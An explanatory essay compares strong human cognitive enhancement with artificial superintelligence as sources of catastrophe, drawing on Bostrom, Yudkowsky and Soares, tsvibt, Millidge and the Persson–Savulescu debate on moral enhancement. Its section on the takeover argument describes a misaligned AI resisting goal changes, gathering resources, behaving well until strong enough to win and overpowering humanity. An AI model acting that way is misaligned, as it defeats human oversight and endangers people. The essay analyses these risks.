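# Human cognitive enhancement as a catastrophic risk, compared with artificial superintelligence

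## Enhanced people, superintelligent machines and the ways either could cause a catastrophe

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a person's ability to think, learn or solve problems above what it would otherwise be. Most are ordinary, like schooling and coffee. A small literature covers technology that would make some people far more intelligent than anyone now alive, and whether such people, or the effort to create them, could cause a disaster as large as the one many researchers fear from artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) attributed humanity's dominance on Earth to its brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth. Both worries start from this observation, because anything far more intelligent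 than present-day humans, whether a person or a machine, could upset that dominance.

### Enhancement and the IQ scale

Scholars usually define enhancement broadly. Sandberg and Bostrom (2006) called it "the amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind", and Bostrom (2008), in *Smart Policy*, counted the World Wide Web and peer-reviewed journals as examples. The biomedical methods of that time produced modest gains, typically 10 to 20% on some test task. Nobody expects gains that small to cause a catastrophe, so the debate needs a narrower term, "strong enhancement", which means a gain large enough to turn an average person into a genius, roughly 30 to 50 IQ points or more. No existing method comes near this. The IQ figure comes from *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), an essay by the blogger tsvibt, who works on "human intelligence amplification" (HIA) and favours it.

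An IQ score ranks a person within a population. Test makers scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15 points. They also fit the scores to a bell curve, so scores become much rarer with each SD further from the average.

| Distance above average | IQ | Share of people above it | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 SD | 115 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
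| +2 SD | 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| +3 SD | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 250,000 |
| +5 SD | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| +6 SD | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| +7 SD | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | fewer than 1 |

The last column gives only a sense of scale, because it treats the whole world as one population with an average of 100. Even so, it shows that the effect of strong enhancement depends heavily on who receives it. Fifty extra points would take an average person to 150, a level that about 1 person in 2,300 exceeds. Millions of such people are already alive, and society copes with them. The same fifty points would take someone from 145 to 195, which is about 1 in 8 billion, or roughly the highest scorer on Earth. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), also by tsvibt, goes further and sets the goal of creating many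 people 7 SDs above the mean, a level that, going by the bell curve, probably no one has ever reached. It stops there because, it argues, going higher would add unnecessary risk.

IQ is only a partial measure of the ability to solve problems. The 2026 essay counts political charisma, good judgement, creativity, empathy and performance under stress as parts of intelligence, and says IQ is "far from capturing everything" in that list. A would-be ruler or plotter would need several of the abilities that IQ misses. IQ scores are also ranks, so they don't show how much more a person at 190 could do than a person at 160, and test makers cannot find enough people at such levels to calibrate a test. Researchers keep using IQ because it is easy to measure. For the same reason, they would probably aim enhancement at it, and might raise the measured abilities while leaving the others unchanged.

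### Superintelligence and the takeover argument

The IQ scale is not useful for measuring ASI. Bostrom listed advantages that human tests don't cover: an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, a machine may be better designed for learning, and each new copy of it can start with everything its predecessors knew.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm on a global scale, such as a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count, even if it killed nobody. Alignment is how well an agent's aims match what the people it affects want or value. Writers mostly use the term for AI systems, but it applies equally well to people.

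The standard argument for fearing ASI starts from the fact that developers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they can neither dictate nor fully inspect the aims a system ends up with. Intelligence does not guarantee good aims, because a skilled planner can pursue almost any goal. And for almost any goal, a system will achieve more if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops people from changing its goal. A misaligned ASI would therefore have a reason to take control from humans. It would also be able to, because it would be better than they are at strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and it might behave well until it was strong enough to win. People might then die in the struggle, or because the system used the land and energy they depend on for other purposes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research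 organisation Forethought, reduces the danger to two conditions: the AI must be misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. The comparison with enhanced people depends largely on whether they would meet either condition.

In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) called the strongest versions of this argument speculative, partly because no one had shown that an AI architecture could improve itself. That objection is now weaker. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. Humans still direct that research, so AI is not yet improving itself unaided, but the forecasters expect it to surpass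 the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows its progress.

As of late 2026, AI falls short of ASI but exceeds most experts at some kinds of work. In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines, which independent mathematicians checked by computer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Models' judgement lags behind, and METR's staff found no use for any of the AI evaluations that models designed for them, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable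 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### History of the comparison

The fear of runaway intelligence dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) developed Good's idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and listed biological improvement of the human brain as one of four paths to superhuman intelligence. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human minds would be safer, but a reviewer of the draft objected that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Bioethicists took up enhancement as a major topic in the 2000s, and from 2008 philosophers debated whether it was too dangerous to make people cleverer without also making them morally better. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* turned attention back to machines, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky and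 Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yet Yudkowsky also sees human enhancement as a way out, since enhanced people might solve the alignment problem that present-day researchers cannot. tsvibt (2025) defended that hope in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, and the second part, in January 2026, collected the reasons to doubt it. By March 2026 *New cause area* was recommending enhancement to charitable donors as a way to reduce existential risk, while acknowledging that it might not.

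### Four routes from enhancement to catastrophe

In the simplest case, a malicious individual who wanted to kill on a vast scale, and who had the ability of a great scientist, might design a pathogen that an ordinary terrorist could not. This risk depends on how many people are enhanced, what fraction of them want mass death, and how much enhancement improves their chance of success. Enhancement would remove the main obstacle if such people are held back today mostly by lack of skill, but it would help them much less if they fail for lack of materials, helpers or time.

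A group of enhanced people could come to rule without wishing to harm anyone. Its members might win elections, own the leading companies and advise governments until nobody else had much say. This would be an extreme form of power concentration, in which one person or a small group gains control over society. tsvibt thinks a technology that few can obtain could lead there either because a minority with deviant morals captures it or because the people who have it start to deviate. A large first generation of enhanced people might also form a close community. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that they could then share the same mistakes and check one another's reasoning less, while everyone else trusted them too much. Such rule would be an existential catastrophe only if it were both bad and permanent. Permanence is harder to establish, since ruling groups have so far always lost power in the end.

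Enhanced people could also do great damage by succeeding at the research their supporters hope they will do. More first-rate scientists would make more discoveries, and some of those would make mass killing easier. Good character among the enhanced would give only limited protection, because ordinary people could use what a conscientious inventor had discovered. The 2026 essay compares the danger to a three-year-old suddenly having an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. tsvibt had earlier argued that brainpower instead favours good outcomes because they are harder to achieve. Anyone can cut a patient open, for example, but surgery takes knowledge. This is a fair point about which projects lack ideas, but it does not settle which results come first, and a new weapon can do its damage in the years before anyone finds a defence.

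Finally, enhanced people might speed up the development of AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that added intelligence helps most where progress depends on very difficult ideas, which is truer of basic AI research than of lawmaking or public persuasion. Very clever people may also find AI research unusually attractive. The resulting disaster would be an ASI takeover partly caused by enhancement, so adding separate risk estimates for the two technologies would count it twice. People enhanced as embryos would need about two decades to become researchers, so they could hasten ASI only if it had not arrived by then.

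A precaution against one of these dangers can make another worse. Giving everyone access to enhancement would make it harder for a small group to rule, but would also make the same abilities available to more people who might misuse them. tsvibt thinks wide access is worth this risk because it would also strengthen the majority that restrains wrongdoers. Strictly selecting who gets enhanced would leave fewer people able to misuse these abilities but make it easier for a small group to rule, and whoever did the selecting would have considerable power.

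### Per person, per technology or this century

How enhancement compares with ASI depends on the unit of comparison. One option is to compare a single enhanced human with a single ASI. The human has one body, thinks at the speed of neurons and needs years of education, while the ASI might run as thousands of copies at once and so resemble a population more than an individual. Nearly everyone who compares them this way will find the ASI more dangerous.

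The gap in risk may narrow if we compare the technologies as a whole instead of individual people and machines. The risk from enhancement then includes the effects of everyone who would ever receive it, including what they would invent and how they would influence AI. That total could be large, but it could also be negative if enhanced researchers prevented more disasters than they caused. Developing enhancement could therefore be a serious gamble even if no enhanced individual would be remotely as dangerous as an ASI.

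The risk each technology poses over this century also depends on how likely it is to arrive, and when. If ASI comes within a few years, strong enhancement has almost no time to cause a catastrophe first. If governments halt AI development for several decades, enhanced people could grow up in a world without ASI, and enhancement would make up a larger share of the remaining risk. Bostrom also included human enhancement among the technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly, so the first strongly enhanced people may get their abilities from an ASI and live alongside it from the start.

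## The view that enhanced people are far less dangerous than superintelligent AI

Some of the writers who fear ASI most also want to make people more intelligent. They expect an enhanced person to be far less dangerous than a machine of equal ability, because the person would still want roughly what other people want. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt, and Eliezer Yudkowsky hold this view, and Nick Bostrom has defended a milder version.

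### The supporters and their claims

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book's main claim is that humans will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a supplement on the book's website, they explain why they would trust enhanced people more than AI. "Humans come 'pre-aligned' in a way that AIs don't," they write, and they argue that the smartest humans share everyone else's basic prosocial motives.

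Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing what they call modest enhancement, which would produce people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. They think any problems would be manageable if these people were visibly altruistic from the start, gained intelligence only slowly and worked in an institution with well-designed incentives. Even so, they call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. Their confidence is about a carefully chosen research team, and it doesn't automatically extend to a world in which any parent can use enhancement to have a genius child.

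tsvibt's version covers more people, since *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone. His starting point is that greater ability helps people get what they value, which usually includes the welfare of their families and their society. He admits exceptions, such as the people who sell cigarettes and leaded petrol. He also supports enhancement partly because Yudkowsky does, and calls Yudkowsky the best thinker on reducing the risk from AI. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

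Bostrom was more concerned with who should be in charge when ASI arrives. Writing in The Conversation, he called enhancing human cognition first "perhaps the most attractive path" to machine superintelligence. He proposed combining genetic engineering with better institutions, to make people collectively wiser as well as individually cleverer. He conceded that smarter people would also build superintelligent machines sooner, but he thought the change would still go better with "a more competent breed of human" overseeing it. His argument assumes that enhanced people would mean at least as well as the people they replaced. Leading AI researchers surveyed at the time gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, which would have left time for a generation of enhanced children to grow up, but current forecasts leave much less time.

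### The argument from closeness

The central argument has five steps:

1. A newborn already has the makings of fear, love, guilt, empathy and language. Evolution supplied them, so parents don't have to.
2. Ordinary care and schooling are therefore enough to turn most children into adults who would not kill or rob their neighbours.
3. Enhancement raises some of a child's abilities and leaves this inheritance in place.
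4. An AI starts without the inheritance. Developers have to create its aims from nothing, through a training process that no one fully understands.
5. An enhanced person and an AI of equal ability would therefore use that ability very differently, so equal ability does not mean equal danger.

This view depends largely on whether enhanced people would keep the values they inherit as humans. The online essay *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* argues that an entity's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is made, so a small change in its make-up should cause only a small change in its values. Since people who grow up in present-day societies have fairly good values, somewhat modified people in somewhat modified societies should too. The essay compares this to archery: humanity drew the target of "good values" largely around the spot where its own arrow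 had landed, so shooting a similar arrow in a similar way is a decent method of hitting it again.

Similarity to human minds matters even to someone who thinks human morality is nothing special, because people will judge enhanced humans and AI systems by human standards, and a mind built like theirs is more likely to meet those standards. But this is only a presumption, since a small brain injury can change someone's character, and a genetic change could do the same.

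Enhanced people would also need the same air and food as everyone else, so they could not easily make the planet unlivable for others without harming themselves. Most would have relatives and friends who were not enhanced, which would give them a reason, which an ASI would lack, to care about unenhanced people. Laws that protected those relatives from fraud would also protect other unenhanced people.

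The same essay goes further than most supporters would. It argues that if enhanced people formed their own state and wiped out the rest of humanity, that would be very bad, but the future would still be a human one. This is a judgement about the distant future, and it doesn't lessen the harm to the eight billion people killed. Someone who accepts it can consider enhanced people much less of a threat than ASI without thinking they are much less likely to kill.

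Closeness to existing humans favours some methods of enhancement over others. Altering the genes of an embryo starts with a working human design and adjusts it. Whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as that brain did, has to rebuild the design from scratch. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* rates emulation as the method most likely to produce distorted or alien values. Emotions and drives depend heavily on structures beneath the brain's cortex, which would be harder to model because their physiology varies more than the cortex's. Engineers would also fill many gaps with whatever made the simulation work, whereas a human mind takes shape during a childhood among other people. Bostrom likewise expected the first emulations to be crude and to result in "a distorted human-ish mind". Emulation would also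 produce the minds most like ASI in power, because a skull would not limit their growth or copying.

### Why tsvibt would stop near +7 SD

tsvibt's target of 7 SDs above the average follows from the same reasoning. He sets it that high because he thinks the safe creation of advanced AI will require philosophical work that nobody now alive could complete in the few decades available. He would go no higher because every change to the process that creates humans carries risks. The evidence that people are mostly decent also comes from ordinary people, and it says less about someone the further that person is from the ordinary range.

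A simplified model shows why +7 SD might still count as close. Suppose that intelligence depended on 10,000 genetic variants with equal effects, and that everyone had an even chance of inheriting the favourable version of each. The average person would have 5,000 favourable versions, and the standard deviation would be 50. Someone at +6 SD would have 5,300, and someone at +7 SD would have 5,350. The person at +7 SD would have an unusual combination of variants that are each common in the population today.

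However, the model ignores side effects. A variant that raises intelligence may also affect personality, and variants may act differently in combination than alone. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) objects that scientists could not discover such effects in advance, because they find the relevant variants by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people, hardly any of whom are at the extremes. He thinks the creators of enhanced people would know as little about the outcome as AI developers know about what the next tenfold increase in scale will bring.

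Millidge discusses more extreme people than tsvibt does, with IQs in the 300s. An IQ of 300 is about 13 SDs above the average. In the simplified model, such a person would have nearly 5,700 favourable versions, which would put them further above today's top scorers than those scorers are above the average. The objection is much stronger at that level than at +7 SD. But tsvibt's limit is only a recommendation, and a government or a competitive parent who wanted more could ignore it.

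### Human values under extreme conditions

Even if enhancement left a person's values untouched, those values might stop working well. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data, and in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written on AI safety, sees no reason to think that human values are any different. People might gain so much power so quickly, or face such novel situations, that their moral development could not keep up. Dai was writing about people who had gained power through obedient AI systems, but the same could happen to someone whose own mind outgrew everyone else's.

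People learn fairness, for example, among rough equals whose cooperation they need and who will probably notice if they cheat. That sense of fairness would be untested in someone who needed nobody's help and could deceive anyone. Good behaviour by people without power is also poor evidence of how they would behave with it. For the same reason, AI researchers don't trust a system merely because it behaves well while they can switch it off. A very clever person could also construct persuasive arguments for terrible acts, and might act on one where a less clever person would trust the feeling that something had gone wrong.

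tsvibt raised a similar worry about upbringing in the course of listing every reason he could think of to doubt his own position, though he does not believe all of them. Extremely intelligent children would be "out of distribution", by which he meant unlike the people whom society knows how to deal with. Adults might be worse at teaching them ethics, giving them friends of similar ability or noticing when they lied. Parents who adopted a controversial technology early might be unusually reckless and raise reckless children. Persecution could make enhanced people antisocial or nihilistic. All of this weakens the claim that a new human needs only a little shaping, because the people doing the shaping might not understand the child.

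Dai's objection has two parts, and the one about speed is easier to answer. A person enhanced as an embryo develops the extra ability over about twenty years, while parents and teachers raise them and their conscience matures. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* adds that biological enhancement would be slow enough for people and governments to think about each step. An adult who gained the same ability within a month would have none of these advantages.

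It is harder to judge how enhanced people's values would hold up in new conditions. People have already taken their values into conditions very unlike those in which they evolved, including cities of ten million strangers and governments that control nuclear weapons. The record includes both the abolition of slavery and the genocides of the twentieth century, which suggests that human values can survive new conditions but don't do so reliably. No such record exists for people at +7 SD. Studies of gifted people, discussed later, provide some evidence, but they don't show how people that far above average would behave.

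Dai does not conclude that AI would be safer. When a questioner in an online discussion described his preferred plan as a pause in AI development combined with human enhancement, Dai replied without correcting this description. He also wrote that most people lack the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition they would need to reflect well on their values. If he is right, people today are not a safe baseline either, and higher intelligence might correct some of the faults he fears.

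### What AI training instils

Millidge disputes the other half of the comparison, the claim that AI systems start so far behind. He argues that anyone who looked at humans as an AI safety researcher looks at a machine would be alarmed. People want power, status and pleasure for themselves. Clever psychopaths plan betrayals and hide them, and wealth or power tends to corrupt people who once behaved well. He then compares the tools available for correcting each kind of mind:

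| | AI system | Enhanced person |
|---|---|---|
| Learning process | Developers know the algorithm and the rewards | Scientists do not know how the brain learns |
| Experience | Developers choose the training data | Children find their own information and may reject what adults teach them |
| Monitoring | Developers can read a system's written reasoning and examine its internal activity | Brain scans reveal little, and the person knows about them |
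| Correcting a fault | Developers can pause the system, restore an earlier version or retrain it | Nobody can restore an earlier state of a brain |
| Testing a new design | Developers can train and compare many systems | Each test takes about 20 years |
| Number to align | One system, which developers can then copy | Every person separately |

Millidge also thinks biological closeness matters less than supporters suppose. In his view, the morals that people most want AI systems to have are mainly cultural and pass from person to person through language, so a system that learns from human writing could acquire them in much the same way. Other critics add that AI companies deliberately select for benevolent behaviour in training, whereas evolution selected for survival and reproduction and left humans with a capacity for cruelty and a desire for dominance.

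That contrast is overstated, because evolution also rewarded cooperation. Millidge himself traces many human values to the need to keep societies working together. But that cooperation was among people who needed one another, so his account gives some support to Dai's fear about people who no longer need others.

The advantages in the table may also be smaller in practice than they look. Developers can retrain a system as often as they like, but they need to be able to recognise good aims, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they can. A system may behave well because it cares about people or because good behaviour earned rewards, and developers may be unable to tell which until the system is powerful. An individual person's motives can also be unclear, but genuine concern for others is clearly common among people.

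Millidge considers human variety a drawback because each enhanced person would need to be aligned separately, but variety also limits the damage when alignment fails. Every copy of an AI system shares its hidden flaws, whereas a thousand enhanced people from different families would mostly go wrong in different ways and at different times. A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* would accept 1% of enhanced people being psychopaths, arguing that the rest could deal with them. This is a reasonable reply to the fear of a takeover, which needs many helpers, but a weaker one to the fear of a lone psychopath with a pathogen, because the other 99% would have to stop every attempt.

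## The view that cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement is too dangerous

The best-known philosophical argument against making people more intelligent centers on the lone attacker with a pathogen. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu published it in their 2008 paper *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* and built on it in a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. They argue that technology has vastly increased people's power to do harm, while their moral character has improved very little by comparison. They conclude that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, meaning interventions to make people more altruistic, fair or self-controlled, and that cognitive enhancement should not outpace it.

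### The steps of the argument

The bioethicist John Harris has been one of their most persistent critics. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the 2008 summary of the argument before attacking it. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals gain the means to kill millions, for example with nuclear or biological weapons.
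3. In a population of billions, some people will want to use those means, even if they are a tiny fraction of the whole.
4. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, so such people would get the means sooner.
5. Moral enhancement strong enough to remove the danger does not exist and probably won't exist soon.
6. Until it does, faster scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse.

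One competent murderer with the right weapon could cause a catastrophe without being superhuman, whereas an ASI takeover requires a machine that can outwit humanity. Persson and Savulescu thought that ordinary education and research might soon allow "a single satanic character" to end all life on Earth, a phrase that the science journalist Ronald Bailey quotes in the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*. Enhancement would only make this possible sooner.

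Harris spends most effort disputing the claim that harming is easier than helping. The 2008 paper had cited the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007, in which one student killed 32 people within minutes. Harris replied with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 helped overpower a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answered that chances to save so many people are very rare. Anyone driving through a city could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but most drivers will never be in a position to save as many. They compared a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed but stands only while nearly all of them stay in place. Similarly, a person might one day end all worthwhile life for ever, which they call "Ultimate Harm", but nobody could guarantee that such life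 would continue for ever.

Persson and Savulescu are right about the opportunities an individual has to do harm. But almost no driver steers into a crowd, and they credit laws and security measures with restraining pilots, doctors and chefs, who could also kill many people. The ease of doing harm leads to a global catastrophe only if one of the rare people who would do it can cause enough damage, so the argument depends heavily on how widely the most destructive weapons spread.

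### A worked example

Suppose that only people more than 4 SDs above the average could make a weapon capable of killing millions. About 250,000 people are above that mark today. Now suppose that enhancement gave everyone 15 IQ points, which is half of what counts as strong enhancement. The share of people above the old mark would rise from 0.003% to 0.135%, or about 43-fold, and their number would reach 10.8 million. The increase would be larger still for a weapon that required rarer ability:

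| Ability needed, on today's scale | Share above it now | Share above it if everyone gains 15 points | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD (IQ 130) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7-fold |
| +3 SD (IQ 145) | 0.135% | 2.3% | 17-fold |
| +4 SD (IQ 160) | 0.003% | 0.135% | 43-fold |
| +5 SD (IQ 175) | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 110-fold |
| +6 SD (IQ 190) | 0.0000001% | 0.00003% | 290-fold |

If 1 person in 100,000 wanted mass death, and such people were equally common at every level of ability, enhancement would raise the number of people both able and willing to cause it from 2 or 3 to about 108. Nearly all of them would score between 160 and 175 on today's scale, no higher than many people now alive. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, the yearly risk of at least one success would rise from about 0.25% to about 10%. The shares in the table follow from the bell curve, but the other numbers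 are invented to illustrate the argument.

Knowledge can have the same effect as enhancement. If a published method or a better tool lowered the ability needed from +4 SD to +3 SD, the number of capable people would rise 43-fold without anyone becoming more intelligent. This is why Persson and Savulescu also worried about scientific progress by ordinary means.

The example also explains why they wanted moral enhancement to be compulsory once it was safe and effective. Moral enhancement would have to reduce the share of malicious people by about 98% to cancel out the increase. Even a perfect treatment that reached 90% of the population would leave about 11 people able and willing, more than four times as many as before. The people who most needed the treatment would also be among the least likely to volunteer.

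### Enhanced defenders

The example leaves out everyone who would try to stop an attack. Enhancement would also increase the number of highly able defenders 43-fold, so they would still outnumber the attackers by about 100,000 to 1. For the total risk to stay the same, the defenders would have to cut each attacker's yearly chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 43,000. If they did better than that, universal enhancement would lower the total risk.

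Harris thinks cognitively enhanced scientists could develop a vaccine against an engineered disease in time. Persson and Savulescu are more pessimistic because of the history of smallpox. The campaign to eradicate it took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas terrorists could start a global epidemic much faster by releasing the virus at major airports. English colonists spread smallpox with infected blankets, which took far less knowledge than preventing it. And if scientists blocked one disease, an attacker could choose another. In 2011 they gave Ebola as an example, because the only vaccine they knew of had worked in monkeys and had to be given within 30 minutes of exposure. Regulators approved a practical Ebola vaccine eight years later, in 2019.

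A modest gain in speed could help defenders a great deal. If cases in an epidemic doubled every week, a single case would become about 8,000 in three months and 67 million in six. Defenders who cut the time needed to make and distribute a vaccine from six months to three could therefore prevent nearly all the deaths. They can also work openly, with public money, and one good vaccine protects against every attacker who uses that disease. But the attacker chooses the weapon and the moment, so enhanced defenders would probably do best against threats they had foreseen and worst against the first use of something new.

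Past IQ gains provide a rough test of this view. Bailey notes that Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002. If all of those points had been real gains in the ability to make weapons, the share of people more than four standard deviations above the 1932 average would have risen about 180-fold. Yet no lone attacker has killed millions, and violence has declined in many places. England's murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6, and the average number of international conflicts fell from six a year in the 1950s to less than one in the new millennium.

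The IQ gains may partly reflect people's growing familiarity with abstract test questions, so this does not refute the example. But it does suggest that something besides a lack of clever people has helped prevent such attacks. Persson and Savulescu accept that violence has declined, but reply that weapons are now so powerful that one outbreak of violence could end all life. A falling murder rate is indeed weak evidence that this won't happen, since it would need to happen only once.

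### The cost of waiting

Harris's main practical objection is that while the world waited for moral enhancement, people would die of diseases that enhanced scientists might have cured, and nobody knows how long the wait would be. Moral enhancement would also do nothing about asteroids or naturally occurring diseases, and little about incompetence. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village would have global village idiots and that one could be too many. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is dangerous, but they claim only that moral enhancement is necessary for safety, not that it is sufficient.

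Elizabeth Fenton argues in *The perils of failing to enhance* that the 2008 paper undervalues what science has to offer. That paper compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton replies that the gain looks small only to people who are already comfortable, and that someone who faces disease or crop failure stands to win much more. She adds that refusing enhancement could itself endanger humanity, for example if only enhanced scientists could have found a way to reverse climate change.

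Her last point weakens the lottery comparison more than her point about the size of the prize. If the possible loss is the whole human future, a large gain for people alive today might still not justify the gamble. But if science also prevents extinction, then refusing the gamble carries a risk of extinction too, and neither side estimates both risks to show which is larger.

Fenton also sees a dilemma in the proposal. Moral enhancement by drugs or genetic changes would require major scientific advances, as Persson and Savulescu said, and cognitive enhancement is a likely way to speed those up. Slowing cognitive enhancement would therefore delay moral enhancement too. In their reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu denied ever wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They had called scientific progress worse in one respect, not worse overall. They asked, "Why can't we have both?" and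 said it would hardly be coherent to obstruct research that might produce moral enhancement in time.

The critics had some reason to read them otherwise, since they wrote in the 2008 paper that there was sufficient reason "not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future". The reply resolves Fenton's dilemma but gives up much of the original warning. If research on cognitive and moral enhancement goes ahead together, cognitive enhancement may still arrive first, and the world would then have to go through the period they had described as too dangerous.

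### Whether better thinking makes better people

Harris also doubts that moral enhancement is a separate project from cognitive enhancement. Racism, for example, usually involves false beliefs about other groups, and education, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced it. He considers these, and whatever generally improves people's reasoning, the only proven methods of moral enhancement. He fears that a drug that weakened hostile emotions would also weaken useful ones, such as anger at someone who tortures the innocent.

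Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but point out that people often know what is right and fail to do it. They suspect that much anti-racism hides a dislike of outsiders that can return when conditions worsen, as in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. This reply is convincing for the danger they have in mind, because a person who plans a mass killing may have no false belief that education could correct, and better reasoning would then only make the plan more effective.

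In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, the philosophers J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon take Harris's point further. They argue that an enhancement counts as cognitive only if it aims at a flourishing mind, which involves more than a stock of knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorises so many sports statistics that he can no longer manage his relationships or make everyday decisions. Despite all he knows, his mind is not flourishing, because he lacks wisdom. In their view wisdom is a moral good as well as a cognitive one, so anyone who aims at true cognitive enhancement must also aim at some moral improvement. They don't claim that one kind of enhancement guarantees the other.

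A close connection has some practical support. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018), in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, reviewed psychological research and concluded that cognitive and moral abilities depend on each other. A longer attention span, for instance, can improve moral behaviour. But scientists could improve memory and reasoning speed without improving wisdom, and the result would be just as dangerous whether or not it met Carter and Gordon's definition of enhancement. Their argument works better as advice about what to aim for.

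### Enhancing the researchers first

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, accept that a malicious minority could misuse cognitive enhancement, and propose a two-stage plan for developing moral enhancement without exposing the world to that danger. At first, regulators would give cognitive enhancement only to scientists trying to develop safe and effective moral enhancement. If the scientists succeeded, moral enhancement would become available to everyone and would be a prerequisite for cognitive enhancement.

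Restricting the first stage to a small group would greatly reduce the risk. If 1 person in 100,000 were malicious (an invented figure), a programme that enhanced 1,000 researchers would have about a 1% chance of including at least one. The plan also avoids compulsion, since people could refuse both treatments.

The proposal would be harder to carry out with some technologies than with others. Regulators might control access to a brain implant, but a drug could leak onto the black market. An embryo cannot consent, so parents would have to accept moral enhancement on the child's behalf. Gordon and Ragonese concede that progress in other fields would be slower during the first stage, and if moral enhancement never worked, that stage would never end. The moral enhancement requirement would also apply only to people who sought cognitive enhancement. An unenhanced terrorist could still use enhanced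 scientists' discoveries, which was a large part of the original worry.

### How the authors' view has changed

Persson and Savulescu still think that moral enhancement is urgent, but they have become more favourable to cognitive enhancement. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), they write that humanity needs moral enhancement and "perhaps also cognitive enhancement", because people must predict the consequences of their actions more accurately. They had already moved towards their critics on the role of reason in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), where they argued that effective biological moral enhancement presupposes moral reasoning.

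Their account of the danger has changed too. The 2008 argument assumed that a few people would want to cause mass death. In 2024 they granted that people rarely, if ever, do harm for its own sake, and put more weight on people's tendency to favour themselves, their families and the near future. Because harm is easy to cause, people with these biases hurt others by accident or as a side effect. For example, states might use nuclear or biological weapons to gain power without wanting anyone's death for its own sake.

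This version is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require a mass murderer with the skills of a great scientist. It also makes the case against cognitive enhancement less clear, because more intelligence could prevent many accidents and miscalculations, even though it wouldn't change a determined killer's motives. But many more people would need moral enhancement, since nearly everyone is partial to their own family and friends.

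### Whether moral enhancement works

Persson and Savulescu based their case that biology could improve morals partly on evidence that character is partly biological. They cited identical twins' similar sense of fairness, and research that found greater empathy in women than in men. They also cited studies that linked the hormone oxytocin with trust, and antidepressants that act on serotonin with cooperation. A 2012 study that Savulescu co-wrote found that propranolol, a heart drug, reduced unconscious racial bias. But in their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu wrote that such treatment was possible in practice "only to a very small extent".

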